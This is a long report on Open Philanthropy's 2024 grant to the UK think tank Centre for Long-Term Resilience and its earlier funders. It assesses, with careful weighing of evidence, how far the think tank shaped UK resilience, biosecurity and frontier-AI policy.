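# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the think tank's influence on UK policy

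## CLTR's founding and its first funders, 2019 to 2023

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in Whitehall, London's government district, that advises the UK government on extreme risks. CLTR defines these as high-impact threats with global reach, and its examples include natural and AI-engineered pandemics, major accidents from the use of AI in critical infrastructure, and the handover of important decisions to AI systems. Nuclear war and extreme climate change would also fit the definition, but CLTR does not currently work on them.

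In August 2024 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, awarded CLTR £4 million over three years. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. At the time of the grant it ran two broad programmes, one on global health and wellbeing, which included farm animal welfare and scientific research, and one on global catastrophic risks, which included biosecurity and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy and several of CLTR's other backers have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

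By August 2024, though, funders other than Open Philanthropy had supported CLTR for almost five years, and much of the policy influence its supporters attribute to it dates from those years. Any assessment of what Open Philanthropy's funding achieved therefore has to start with the earlier funders.

### Founding and methods

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded CLTR, at first under the name Alpenglow. The company behind it is still called Alpenglow Group Limited, so the old name appears in grant lists long after the think tank dropped it. The company's entry in the UK company register, Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED*, lists Mercer as a director from 11 November 2019 and Dannreuther from 18 December 2020. Dannreuther left the board at the end of 2024, according to the company-data service Endole. Mercer became a director a few weeks before the first reports of Covid-19,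 which CLTR now uses as its standard example of what an extreme risk can do.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was founded on the idea that immediate political problems constantly pull policymakers' attention away from long-term ones. It sees this as a permanent feature of modern government. CLTR offers officials outside expertise, the "extra hands" they lack, in the form of practical steps. Many of these are small and cheap, and CLTR compares their cost to an insurance premium. It concentrates on the UK because it thinks the country can test policies that others then copy, convene other governments, and influence the United States and the European Union.

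CLTR works more like an adviser than a research institute. EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a wiki entry on the main online forum of effective altruism, describes staff who give expert advice on policy decisions and "red-team" them, or search them for weak points. They also hold workshops across sectors, draft recommendations, and help outside specialists into placements in government. The work covers AI, biosecurity, and risk management, meaning how a government identifies, assesses and prepares for every kind of extreme risk. Much of this work leaves no public record, which makes CLTR's effect harder to measure. Comments on draft strategies and details of placements, for example, are usually not published.

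CLTR says it is inspired by the academic study of existential and global catastrophic risk, risk management in private companies, civil service reform and global health security. It also draws on social justice and "some of the ideas" of effective altruism, chiefly looking for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It describes itself as independent and non-partisan. According to the EA Forum, Mercer, Dannreuther and the philosopher Toby Ord published *Future Proof*, on the UK's resilience to extreme risks, in June 2021.

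### A preliminary $100,000

CLTR's earliest grant on public record came in April 2021, about 17 months after Mercer became a director. There is no public record of who funded the work before that. The grant was $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which collects donations and regrants them to projects connected with effective altruism. Unlike most of CLTR's early funders, EAIF published its reasons for the grant.

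Michelle Hutchinson, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, assessed CLTR in the fund's *May 2021* (2021). She described its aim as bringing policymakers together with people who research the long-run future. In CLTR's favour, she wrote that it seemed to have made contacts in both groups and was starting to get concrete results from them. It also had plans to expand and plenty of room for more money.

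Hutchinson worried less about CLTR itself than about the research it relied on. CLTR's theory of change, its account of how it would have an effect, depended on usable proposals from longtermist research, which gives great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. If that research yielded too few specific policy recommendations, CLTR would have excellent access to officials but little to tell them. The fund called this a potential "major block". The worry is sensible for any organisation that brings other people's research to policymakers. It also affects how to read the praise, because in April 2021 the fund was backing CLTR for its contacts and promise, with very little policy change to point to.

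The fund called its grant "preliminary" and planned to look at CLTR again in its next round if nobody else had filled the funding gap. The EAIF's total for CLTR in 2021 was $100,000. One secondary database gives $300,000, which would suggest a second, larger grant, but the fund's later reports for that year show none. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) lists 42 grants, none of them to CLTR, and they add up exactly to the reported total of $1,700,346, so no grant is missing from the list. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) does not list CLTR either. It leaves out two grants at the recipients' request, but those total only $11,667, and CLTR is not among the five applications passed to private donors. It is unclear where the other $200,000 in the database comes from.

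The most likely reason there was no follow-up is that CLTR's funding gap had closed. In the same half-year, a much richer donor gave CLTR ten times as much.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

That donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF organises applications, and a changing group of independent assessors recommends grants, guided by the donors' priorities. In each round, the assessors rate how valuable each additional dollar given to an applicant would be. An algorithm then lets them take turns allocating money. The assessors discuss the result and revise their figures, and the donors decide how much to defer to each assessor.

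Tallinn's grant to Alpenglow in the first half of 2021 was $1,013,000, the third largest of that round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $885,000 for the second half of the year. For the first half of 2022, the fund (2022) announced $908,000, second only to a grant to the AI safety group Redwood Research. All three grants were general support for the organisation, not funding for a named project.

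The size of these sums suggests enthusiasm, but SFF did not publish its reasons. The sums also don't imply a consensus, because SFF says its process generally favours applicants whom at least one assessor is excited to fund, rather than those who excite every assessor.

CLTR appears under several headings in the late 2023 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded that works on risks from AI; $226,500 from Tallinn through Lightspeed Grants, a programme that ran alongside SFF's; and $60,000 from Tallinn through SFF itself, followed by $577,000 in brackets.

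The Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (6 December 2023) lists the same $769,000 for the same purpose. The institute was one of the two donors in the SFF round, so both announcements describe a single grant. The grant was about half of the $1,548,000 that the institute gave in the round.

The bracketed $577,000 causes the opposite error. It was a "speculation grant", an advance that SFF awards before the assessors have finished. Under SFF's rules, an advance larger than the final recommendation replaces it. CLTR was therefore due $577,000 from this source, $517,000 more than the $60,000 the assessors finally recommended. This brings the total for the round to $1,572,500, not the $829,000 that some secondary lists report after adding $769,000 and $60,000. SFF's own totals confirm this. SFF says that advances, plus one grant that Tallinn made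 unilaterally, exceeded the recommendations by $2.51 million across all applicants, and the individual excesses reach that figure only if CLTR's $517,000 is included.

### The other donors, and the whole list

CLTR's annual report for 2022, as summarised on the EA Forum, lists two further donors. The Powoki Foundation, which is concerned with synthetic biology and advanced AI, gave $100,000. An unnamed private foundation gave over £1 million; its main interests are impact investing, social responsibility, and grants that benefit low- and middle-income countries. Founders Pledge, a charity whose entrepreneur members promise to give away part of their wealth, includes CLTR in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, without an amount.

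| Date | Donor | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | EA Infrastructure Fund |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,013,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $885,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| First half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $908,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| In the 2022 annual report | Unnamed private foundation | Over £1 million | EA Forum |
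| In the 2022 annual report | Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | EA Forum |
| Second half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $226,500 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, speculation grant | $577,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Date not given | Founders Pledge | Not published | Founders Pledge |

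Tallinn gave about $3.61 million of the roughly $4.58 million in dollar grants, or nearly four-fifths. If the unnamed foundation's contribution was not far above £1 million, he supplied more than half of all the listed funding. The SFF figures are intended amounts, and SFF warned in 2021 and 2022 that some grants might fall through for practical reasons, so CLTR may have received different amounts.

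The donors also formed a fairly small circle. Tallinn gave $699,000 to the EAIF in late 2021, after the EAIF had made its grant to CLTR. The funders' agreement that CLTR was worth supporting is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected funders would be.

Tallinn's 2021 and 2022 grants reached Alpenglow through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and the 2023 grants came through Founders Pledge. Both organisations were intermediaries for these grants, though they could be mistaken for donors.

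### What Founders Pledge saw in CLTR

In August 2023 Founders Pledge published a profile recommending CLTR to donors. According to the copy that Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* stored in March 2026, Founders Pledge argued that new technologies create risks that could be catastrophic if governments manage them badly. It said that decision-makers struggle to give these risks proper attention and often lack expertise in AI safety, biosecurity and risk management. In its view, CLTR has that expertise and turns it into concrete recommendations, mainly for the UK government. Founders Pledge added that the UK influences how the rest of the world prepares, so a policy change there may also matter abroad.

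Founders Pledge also credited CLTR with "mainstreaming" extreme risks among politicians, other think tanks and the media.

The EAIF had feared that CLTR would offer too few specific recommendations. Two years later, Founders Pledge presented such recommendations as CLTR's strength and said the government had taken them up in a defence strategy for AI and a national biosecurity strategy. Uptake by the government is much better evidence of influence than contacts are, but this evidence is not independent, because Founders Pledge supported both claims by linking to CLTR's own commentary on the strategies.

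In a later report on advanced AI, Founders Pledge again recommended CLTR, along with three other organisations. It made the broader argument that philanthropists have to step in because AI companies race ahead without enough caution, while governments lack the resources and skills to restrain them and are open to capture by the industry.

The summary that the Future of Life Institute published with its $769,000 grant is largely CLTR's description of itself, changed from the first person to the third. Tallinn and the institute together gave almost all of the dollar total, but neither published an assessment of their own. The most candid assessment came from another funder, which gave $100,000.

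### Whether Open Philanthropy gave anything earlier

Open Philanthropy's August 2024 grant to CLTR was most probably its first, as no earlier one is known. *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024), Open Philanthropy's announcement of the grant, mentions no previous support. Open Philanthropy often mentions such support when it funds a grantee again. For example, its notice of a 2024 grant to the Council on Strategic Risks, a US security think tank, contains the words "This follows our May 2023 support". The EA Forum's summary of CLTR's funding up to mid-2022 does not include Open Philanthropy either. However, a small or unannounced grant could be absent from these sources.

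The dates rule out one possible indirect route for Open Philanthropy's money to reach CLTR, through the EAIF. Open Philanthropy gave the fund $500,000 to regrant, as it explained in *Centre for Effective Altruism*. But Daniel and colleagues reported that award in November 2021, seven months after the fund's payout to CLTR, and described it as an early result of a new effort to approach large funders. The fund then reported no further grant to CLTR that year. People sometimes assume an earlier link, perhaps partly because the $500,000 went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which also passed on Tallinn's money to Alpenglow.

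The private foundation that gave £1 million or more remains unidentified, but it was probably not Open Philanthropy. The size of the gift, the anonymity and the foundation's interest in health and economic growth in poorer countries would all fit Open Philanthropy. But the foundation's description also includes impact investing and social responsibility, which are not among Open Philanthropy's focus areas, and it omits AI and biosecurity, the obvious reasons for Open Philanthropy to be interested in CLTR.

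## CLTR's part in UK resilience, defence and biosecurity policy, 2021 to 2025

The best test of the policy influence supporters attribute to CLTR is the Resilience Framework, the government's December 2022 plan for preparing the country for emergencies up to 2030. CLTR had made its requests in writing beforehand, the government published a list of the evidence it used, and CLTR then explained publicly where the framework fell short. Most of CLTR's other work is much less well documented.

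An acknowledgement from the government is the best evidence of CLTR's influence, because officials know what they read and gain little by crediting a small think tank. The next best evidence is a phrase or design that only CLTR had proposed and that later appears in a government document, since coincidence is unlikely. A dated request that comes before a matching policy is weaker evidence. It shows that CLTR could have had an effect, but others may have asked for the same thing, or officials may already have made up their minds. CLTR's own claims are the weakest evidence, since it depends on donors who want to see results. Even an acknowledgement does not establish what the government would have done without CLTR.

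### What CLTR and its allies asked for

The government originally planned a full resilience strategy. In its 2021 Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, it promised to build resilience to "low probability, catastrophic-impact events". In July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, opened a public call for evidence on a National Resilience Strategy. She said the government needed to follow the work of organisations such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Toby Ord worked. *Future Proof*, which Ord wrote with CLTR's founders, had come out a month earlier.

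Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran a Cambridge University research centre on existential risk, wrote the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* (2022), which set out what the strategy should contain. They began with the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country, which looked only two years ahead. A danger that builds up over a decade, or has a small chance of striking in any one year, can easily look minor over so short a period. They wanted the assessment to look "well beyond" two years ahead.

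Their largest request was for the government to reorganise how it manages risk, using the "three lines of defence" model from finance and other private industries. Departments would form the first line, each managing the risks in its own field. The second line would be an office under a Government Chief Risk Officer, who would assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their response. The third would be an independent National Extreme Risks Institute, which would review the government's preparations and give a second opinion.

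The separation matters because a department that checks its own work has little reason to report bad news. Ord and his co-authors thought that the existing system let urgent business crowd out extreme risks, and that having no single person accountable could lead to inaction in the first days of a crisis.

They also wanted a National Centre for Biosecurity, better tracking of progress in AI, and more technical AI expertise in government. Once the UK had improved its own defences, it would urge other countries to copy the three lines. It would also promote annual meetings of chief risk officers and work with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand towards a possible treaty.

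The EAIF's early fear that CLTR would have too few specific recommendations had not come true by 2022. But few of these ideas were CLTR's alone, so it could not have claimed full credit even if the government had adopted them all. The three authors credited the idea of the biosecurity centre to the Future of Humanity Institute and a parliamentary committee. They cited a House of Lords committee that had already called for a Chief Risk Officer, and noted with approval that Whitehall was already exploring the three lines model.

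### What the government adopted in December 2022

The UK Government (2022) published the Framework that December, about a year and a half after the call for evidence. The government adopted some of the requests, mostly those that changed how officials assess risk, but much less of what would have changed who is accountable to whom.

| Request | Result | What the government committed to |
|---|---|---|
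| NSRA horizon well beyond two years | Adopted in part | Five years, for some risks |
| Better ways to categorise, compare and communicate risks | Largely adopted | Clearer separation of sudden and slow-building risks, several scenarios for some risks, a fuller public risk register |
| Government Chief Risk Officer | Adopted in part, at most | A Head of Resilience to guide departments |
| Three lines of defence, each under a different body | Left out | Lead departments keep their own risks |
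| Independent extreme risks institute | Left out | More outside expertise in the NSRA process |
| National Centre for Biosecurity | Left out | No such centre in the list of actions |
| AI foresight and technical expertise | Left out | No AI measure in the list of actions |
| International meetings of chief risk officers, new UN structures | Left out | Continued cooperation with other countries |

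The Head of Resilience is the hardest of these to judge. Like the post Ord and his co-authors proposed, it put a named official at the centre of government with responsibility across all risks, and it could reasonably count as a success for CLTR. But Ord and his co-authors wanted an officer who could hold ministers to account. The Head of Resilience was to guide best practice, encourage departments to meet standards and test their plans, without cutting across the responsibilities of departments or existing senior officials. The government kept its "lead government department" model, under which one department is responsible for each risk, and described its clarification of departments' roles as "not a radical change".

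The best government acknowledgement of CLTR's work on resilience is in an annex to the Framework, where the UK Government names *Future Proof* among the reports it looked at "to help formulate and inform policy". This is evidence that CLTR's work reached the people who wrote the policy and that they thought it worth mentioning.

The listing may prove little more than that. *Future Proof* is one of 18 reports from outside bodies and government partners in that part of the list, alongside work by the National Audit Office, RAND Europe and St John Ambulance. The government does not connect it to any particular commitment. By contrast, the government said it had reviewed parliamentary reports, including the Lords committee's, to make sure that relevant recommendations were "recognised and reflected" in the Framework. It also received almost 400 submissions and consulted more than 1,000 people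 and organisations.

### CLTR's verdict and the other explanations

In its *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework* (2022), published the same week as the Framework, CLTR called the plan "a welcome first step" and named six areas that needed more work. It praised the longer NSRA horizon, the Head of Resilience, and the promise of clear ownership for every risk, but pointed out that the government had mentioned neither the three lines of defence nor a Chief Risk Officer. It wanted a horizon of 15 to 25 years for slow-building catastrophic and existential risks, since five years would miss some of them. It also said AI, climate and biosecurity should have featured more prominently, and asked where the money for closing gaps would come from.

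This response is more credible than most of what CLTR has written about its own influence, because an organisation that wants to look influential has no obvious motive to publish a list of its failures. It also came before anyone had reason to revise the account in hindsight.

James Ginns, CLTR's head of risk management policy, was blunter when he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2023. He described the Framework as a step in the right direction but not the fundamental change that ministers had once promised (transcript published as *UK Resilience*, 2023). Using a new pathogen as his example, he said that the officials who own that risk should have someone powerful outside their department overseeing them, and that independent experts answerable to Parliament should scrutinise both. He doubted that, without this, anyone could be sure the government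 would carry out and fund its plans.

Ginns's evidence also shows that many people wanted the same changes. He reminded the committee that it had itself called for a chief risk officer, and attributed the proposal for an independent resilience institute to the Lords. Lord Harris of Haringey, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, appeared beside him and also criticised leaving each risk to one department. Harris quoted a proposal by the former minister Oliver Letwin for a national resilience committee modelled on the Climate Change Committee, the statutory body that advises the government on climate policy. CLTR had suggested the same model in December.

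It is hard to say how much credit CLTR deserves for the Framework, because a minister who had never heard of CLTR would have had good reasons to order much of what it contains. The Lords report, "Preparing for extreme risks", had criticised the NSRA for neglecting unlikely and slow-moving dangers a year before the government extended its horizon. Covid-19 had also shown the enormous harm such neglect could do. In the Framework, the government used the pandemic to explain why some risks were too large for one department, and admitted that it had treated pandemic flu as a health emergency and done little planning outside healthcare.

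The overlap can hide CLTR's influence as well as exaggerate it. If CLTR's work helped shape the Lords committee's thinking, CLTR deserves some of the credit the government gives the committee. If officials consulted CLTR privately while drafting, the public record may not show it. Both are possible, but neither should be assumed to have happened.

CLTR's unsuccessful requests are easier to interpret. It repeatedly asked for the three lines of defence, in evidence to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2022, in its response to the Framework in December, and in its *Response to the ‘Integrated Review Refresh 2023’* (2023), after the government had updated its wider security policy. The government had also heard much the same from Parliament, but it did not adopt the model as CLTR wanted it. Any fair estimate of CLTR's influence has to count this failure as well as the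 requests that succeeded.

### The NSRA, defence AI and biosecurity

The longer NSRA horizon is one of the better-supported changes credited to CLTR. CLTR made a dated request before the change, and the government moved in the direction it wanted. But CLTR later asked for 15 to 25 years, and Ginns told the committee that 15 was the minimum, while the government chose five years and only for some risks.

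The change had other likely sources. The government said its changes to the NSRA followed the most substantial review in the assessment's history, which it carried out with the Royal Academy of Engineering. Harris told the same Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that he seemed to remember earlier government assessments looking five and 20 years ahead. If he was right, the idea was an old one that Whitehall had dropped. CLTR was probably one of several bodies pressing for a longer horizon, and the change might well have happened without it.

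The evidence is weaker for the Defence AI Strategy, which the Ministry of Defence published in June 2022. Founders Pledge's claim that CLTR influenced the strategy relies on CLTR's own account. *Future Proof* had made recommendations on AI a year earlier, so the timing is consistent with influence. An acknowledgement from the ministry, or a distinctive phrase in the strategy taken from CLTR's text, would make the claim much stronger.

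CLTR's biosecurity specialists published a fuller commentary on the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023. In *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) welcomed the government's commitment to formal leadership and accountability for biosecurity. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) does contain that commitment, alongside plans to understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The commitment is a reasonable match for CLTR's work, in which clear accountability is a constant theme. But any review of the pandemic would be likely to raise the same theme, and the fact that CLTR welcomed the strategy after it appeared does not show that CLTR caused it.

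The Future of Humanity Institute and a parliamentary committee had already proposed a National Centre for Biosecurity when CLTR and its allies repeated the idea in their 2022 submission. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2026), ministers said they had pledged significant investment to build a "Network of National Biosecurity Centres". Despite the similar name, the new centres may not do the job those earlier bodies had in mind. CLTR may have helped to keep the idea under discussion.

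### From the 2023 update to the Resilience Action Plan

In December 2023 the UK Government (2023) reported on the Framework's first year. It had appointed the Head of Resilience and set up a sub-committee to oversee resilience within the National Security Council, the senior ministerial body on security. It had also started a Catastrophic Impact Programme to clarify who was responsible for the worst risks, and it planned to have outside experts challenge the NSRA regularly.

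In its *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said that a number of important commitments "largely reflect our recommendations in December". It praised five initiatives: the restart of national emergency exercises, the Catastrophic Impact Programme, the expert programme, a public survey on risk, and international work.

The claim is weaker than it sounds because the government had already promised the exercises, the survey, clearer ownership of catastrophic risks and more expert advice in the Framework, before CLTR responded to it. In that response, CLTR commended the exercises and the promise of clear ownership. Its December 2022 advice therefore cannot have prompted those commitments, though it may have encouraged officials to keep them. CLTR may have had an earlier effect, for instance through *Future Proof*, but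 that claim needs separate evidence.

In the same response, CLTR listed what it still wanted, with the three lines, the Chief Risk Officer and the independent institute at the top. It also asked for clearer leadership on risks that cross departments, a scoring system for slow-building risks, and wider use of vulnerability assessments.

The next large policy statement, the Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025), came in July 2025, under a new government and after Open Philanthropy's grant. The government presented it as the result of a review that responded to the public inquiries into Covid-19 and the Grenfell Tower fire. The plan went further than the Framework on the three lines, describing a three-tier model of assurance in which departments check themselves, system leaders check the departments, and auditors check again. The government admitted that it had covered the first two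 tiers and only begun on the third.

That is recognisably the structure CLTR had wanted, but the government attributed it to industry practice and to the Orange Book, its own handbook on managing risk. The wording is too common to be evidence of CLTR's influence. The top tier also differs in the way that mattered most to CLTR, which wanted an institute outside government, with its own statute and a duty to report to Parliament. The government instead planned to strengthen the tier with "red teaming", led by the Government Office for Science, in which experts try to find the faults in a plan.

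The Covid-19 Inquiry had also recommended an independent statutory body. In a separate update on its response to the inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny but said a new statutory body was not necessary. Instead, expert panels with outside chairs would examine plans for the largest emergencies, interview officials and make recommendations, which the government would publish unless security prevented it. The panels were due to begin work in April 2026. They meet part of CLTR's request, but they depend on the Cabinet Office, which instructs the training academy that convenes them. The inquiry's failure to secure a permanent body suggests that the government's reluctance, more than the quality of CLTR's advice, explains why CLTR failed too.

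Leadership on the largest risks became clearer. The Cabinet Office now co-leads planning for each emergency that would affect the whole country, although departments keep their lead role. The government presented this change as a response to the inquiry, so the inquiry is a much more likely cause than CLTR's 2023 request.

CLTR and the government used "vulnerability" to mean different things. CLTR had asked for vulnerability assessments across the NSRA. Ginns meant assessing how strong the existing defences against a risk are and how much control the government has over its source. By 2025 the government had a Risk Vulnerability Tool, which finds areas where many people may need extra help in a crisis, and a panel of experts on vulnerable people. A pilot that the government began with the Royal Academy of Engineering, to assess the government's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios,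 comes closer to what Ginns described.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers 26 slow-building risks, including the effects of AI and of engineering biology, and suggests that readers consider scenarios 20 or more years ahead. This gives policymakers some of the long-term view that CLTR had wanted from the NSRA. The government did not score the risks by probability, however, because it considered this less effective for problems with no clear start or end. It is also unclear whether CLTR would prefer a document separate from the NSRA. In December 2022 it suggested that chronic catastrophic risks might need their own register, but three months later Ginns warned against letting such a register become "secondary or subordinate".

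By July 2025 the UK still had no Chief Risk Officer with authority over ministers, no independent institute reporting to Parliament, no scoring system for chronic risks and no NSRA horizon of 15 years or more. A year later the UK Government (2026) still described the NSRA as an assessment of what might happen within two to five years. In 2025 the government also reversed a change that CLTR liked by putting its long-term resilience work and crisis response back into a single directorate. The Cabinet Office had split them in 2022, and Ginns had welcomed this because emergencies tended to push long-term risks aside.

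## The August 2024 grant and CLTR's work on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

CLTR had been publishing on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) for at least a year when Open Philanthropy made its grant. Several ideas in CLTR's later reports were already in print, so the grant can't have been their source, though it may have kept the think tank going or paid for more staff and more ambitious research.

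### A briefing for the Bletchley summit

In August 2023 the UK government was preparing to host the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) offered ministers a framework for sorting the risks beforehand. CLTR produced the briefing jointly with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Turing's defence and security programme supported the research.

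Janjeva and colleagues divided the life of an AI system into three stages: design, training and testing; first use; and gradual spread through society. They wanted the government to tackle each risk as close to its source as possible. Rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare, would deal with many harms. But people can put a general-purpose model to almost any use, and if models kept improving quickly, it might be impossible to predict all the dangers. Some rules therefore had to apply to developers early on.

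Their nine main recommendations included more information sharing between developers and regulators, systematic recording of AI incidents, and impact assessments before the release of frontier systems. They also proposed "red lines" to keep autonomous agents away from functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent, and asked the government to explore licensing and legal liability for developers.

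It is hard to tell how much any of this affected the summit. The framework was meant to inform the government's priorities for it, but that doesn't show that it did. The government launched an AI Safety Institute the same month, as Verdict reported, but a new institute was not among the briefing's nine main recommendations.

Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report* makes a more direct claim, in a summary that credits CLTR with contributions to the summit. The summary is poor evidence, because CLTR did not mention the summit in its own short announcement of its annual report, which appears below the summary, and the same site's summary of the 2024 grant announcement wrongly identifies CLTR as the grantmaker. In the annual report announcement, CLTR called 2023 a "pivotal year" and said the UK had become a world leader in AI safety, but did not claim credit for this.

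### The case for incident reporting

CLTR developed one of the briefing's recommendations into a full proposal shortly before the July 2024 general election. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane wrote that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had no central, up-to-date picture of them. In aviation and medicine, authorities collect reports of failures and investigate them. Some UK regulators would do the same for AI in their own fields, but Shaffer Shane thought they would probably miss the new kinds of harm that frontier models could cause, and the government would then learn about those harms from the news.

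He proposed three fairly modest steps. The government would start by reporting failures in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending its existing standard for disclosing algorithms used in public services. It would ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps were. DSIT would also build the capacity to investigate incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

Shaffer Shane pointed out that the US and Chinese governments, the EU and a broad range of experts already favoured incident reporting. If DSIT had adopted the idea, CLTR would therefore have been only one possible cause. In September 2025 CLTR was still asking for a duty on companies to report serious incidents.

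### What the grant provided

CLTR announced the grant and opened a match-funding campaign on 10 October 2024, according to the copy of its statement in Longterm Wiki's *New grant announcement and match fund now live*. In addition to its £4 million over three years, Open Philanthropy promised to match donations from others pound for pound, up to £3 million.

The £4 million grant came to $5.12 million at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used, more than all the known dollar grants to CLTR from 2021 to 2023 combined. Spread over three years, it averages £1.33 million, or about $1.7 million, a year, slightly less than the $1.9 million that Jaan Tallinn gave in 2021 alone. The bigger change was the length of the funding. Tallinn's money had come in separate rounds, sometimes two in a year, and a think tank that can't count on the next round will find it hard to offer three-year jobs.

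If CLTR uses the whole match, Open Philanthropy will give £7 million and other donors £3 million, so Open Philanthropy's share will be 70%. If CLTR uses half of it, Open Philanthropy will give £5.5 million out of £7 million, or 79%. Using more of the match therefore makes CLTR less dependent on Open Philanthropy in percentage terms, even though Open Philanthropy pays more. These percentages exclude any other income CLTR may have. With the match fully used, that income would have to exceed £4 million over the same period for Open Philanthropy's share to fall below half.

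A match also doesn't show how much new money it attracted, because a donor who had already decided to support CLTR could trigger the extra £1 just as easily as one persuaded by the offer. The Emerging Challenges Fund, which looks for gaps that other donors can't or won't fill, gave CLTR $150,000 in 2024 for advice on biosecurity and AI policy. If that gift qualified, it would have used less than 4% of the match.

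### What Open Philanthropy explained

Open Philanthropy published very little about its reasons for the grant. It described CLTR as an independent think tank working on resilience to extreme risks, said the grant was for general support, and placed it in two of its focus areas: advanced AI, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, repeats this almost word for word in its grants list.

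On the grant page, Open Philanthropy did not explain why it chose CLTR over other organisations, predict what CLTR would achieve, state any reservations or say how it would measure success. The EA Infrastructure Fund had published its hopes and its main worry about CLTR when it made a grant about one-fiftieth of the size. CLTR gave its own reason for wanting the money in its announcement, citing a "crucial window of opportunity" to shape AI and biosecurity.

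Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant's terms can be guessed at, but not confirmed. General support leaves CLTR free to move staff when a bill or a crisis comes up, which suggests that Open Philanthropy trusted its judgement. The match suggests that Open Philanthropy did not want to be CLTR's only large donor. The choice of two focus areas may mean that it valued having AI and biosecurity specialists in one organisation. Open Philanthropy may well have had a detailed internal case with goals and forecasts, but outsiders can't judge the grant against goals they haven't seen.

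The three-year grant ends in the second half of 2027, so in December 2026 it still had most of a year to run. A decision on renewal would normally come towards the end of the grant.

### Emergency powers instead of model regulation

On 30 September 2025, during the Labour Party's annual conference, CLTR published "Preparing for AI security incidents", again by Shaffer Shane, by then its director of AI policy. According to TIME, which saw the report in advance, it contained 34 proposals that CLTR hoped to see in the government's long-delayed AI bill.

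Shaffer Shane argued that ministers lacked the legal powers to deal with a disaster involving AI, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and would have to rely on laws that were 20 or 50 years old and had nothing to do with AI. He told TIME that ministers who needed to act within hours might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything".

CLTR wanted the government to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they did in an emergency and, if necessary, restrict public access to their models. Companies would have to report serious security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. According to Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, CLTR based its framework on the UK's approach to biological security, with four objectives: anticipation, prevention, preparation and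 response. CLTR also called for a national AI security strategy to match the one for biological security. This is the clearest case since the grant of CLTR applying its knowledge of biosecurity to AI.

The report also put more emphasis on preparing for emergencies than CLTR's earlier work had. In 2023 CLTR and CETaS had wanted the government to intervene early, while companies were still developing their models. CLTR still wanted some prevention in 2025, but Shaffer Shane told TIME that preparing for emergencies meant accepting that such early interventions would not happen, and that more dangerous models would be in wider use than he would like. The change was probably political. Influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington had attacked the EU's rules on AI models, and under the second Trump administration similar British rules risked looking hostile to American business.

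There is a good case for the change, because emergency powers place little burden on companies until something goes wrong, and a government would want them even if it also regulated models. But they work only if officials notice the problem in time, which is why the plan depends heavily on incident reporting. They are also weak against companies beyond the UK's reach, and weaker still against models people have already downloaded, because no order to the developer can recall those copies. CLTR lists research on open-source models among its current priorities, according to the copy of its AI page in Longterm Wiki's *AI*.

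When the report came out, the government had not announced the scope of the AI bill or a date for consultation. In July 2026, parliamentarians complained that a different bill, on cyber security, had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). CLTR was not alone, then, in thinking that UK law was behind on AI. The complaint also suggests that, nearly a year after CLTR's report, the government had still not done enough to satisfy Parliament.

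### Looking for loss of control on social media

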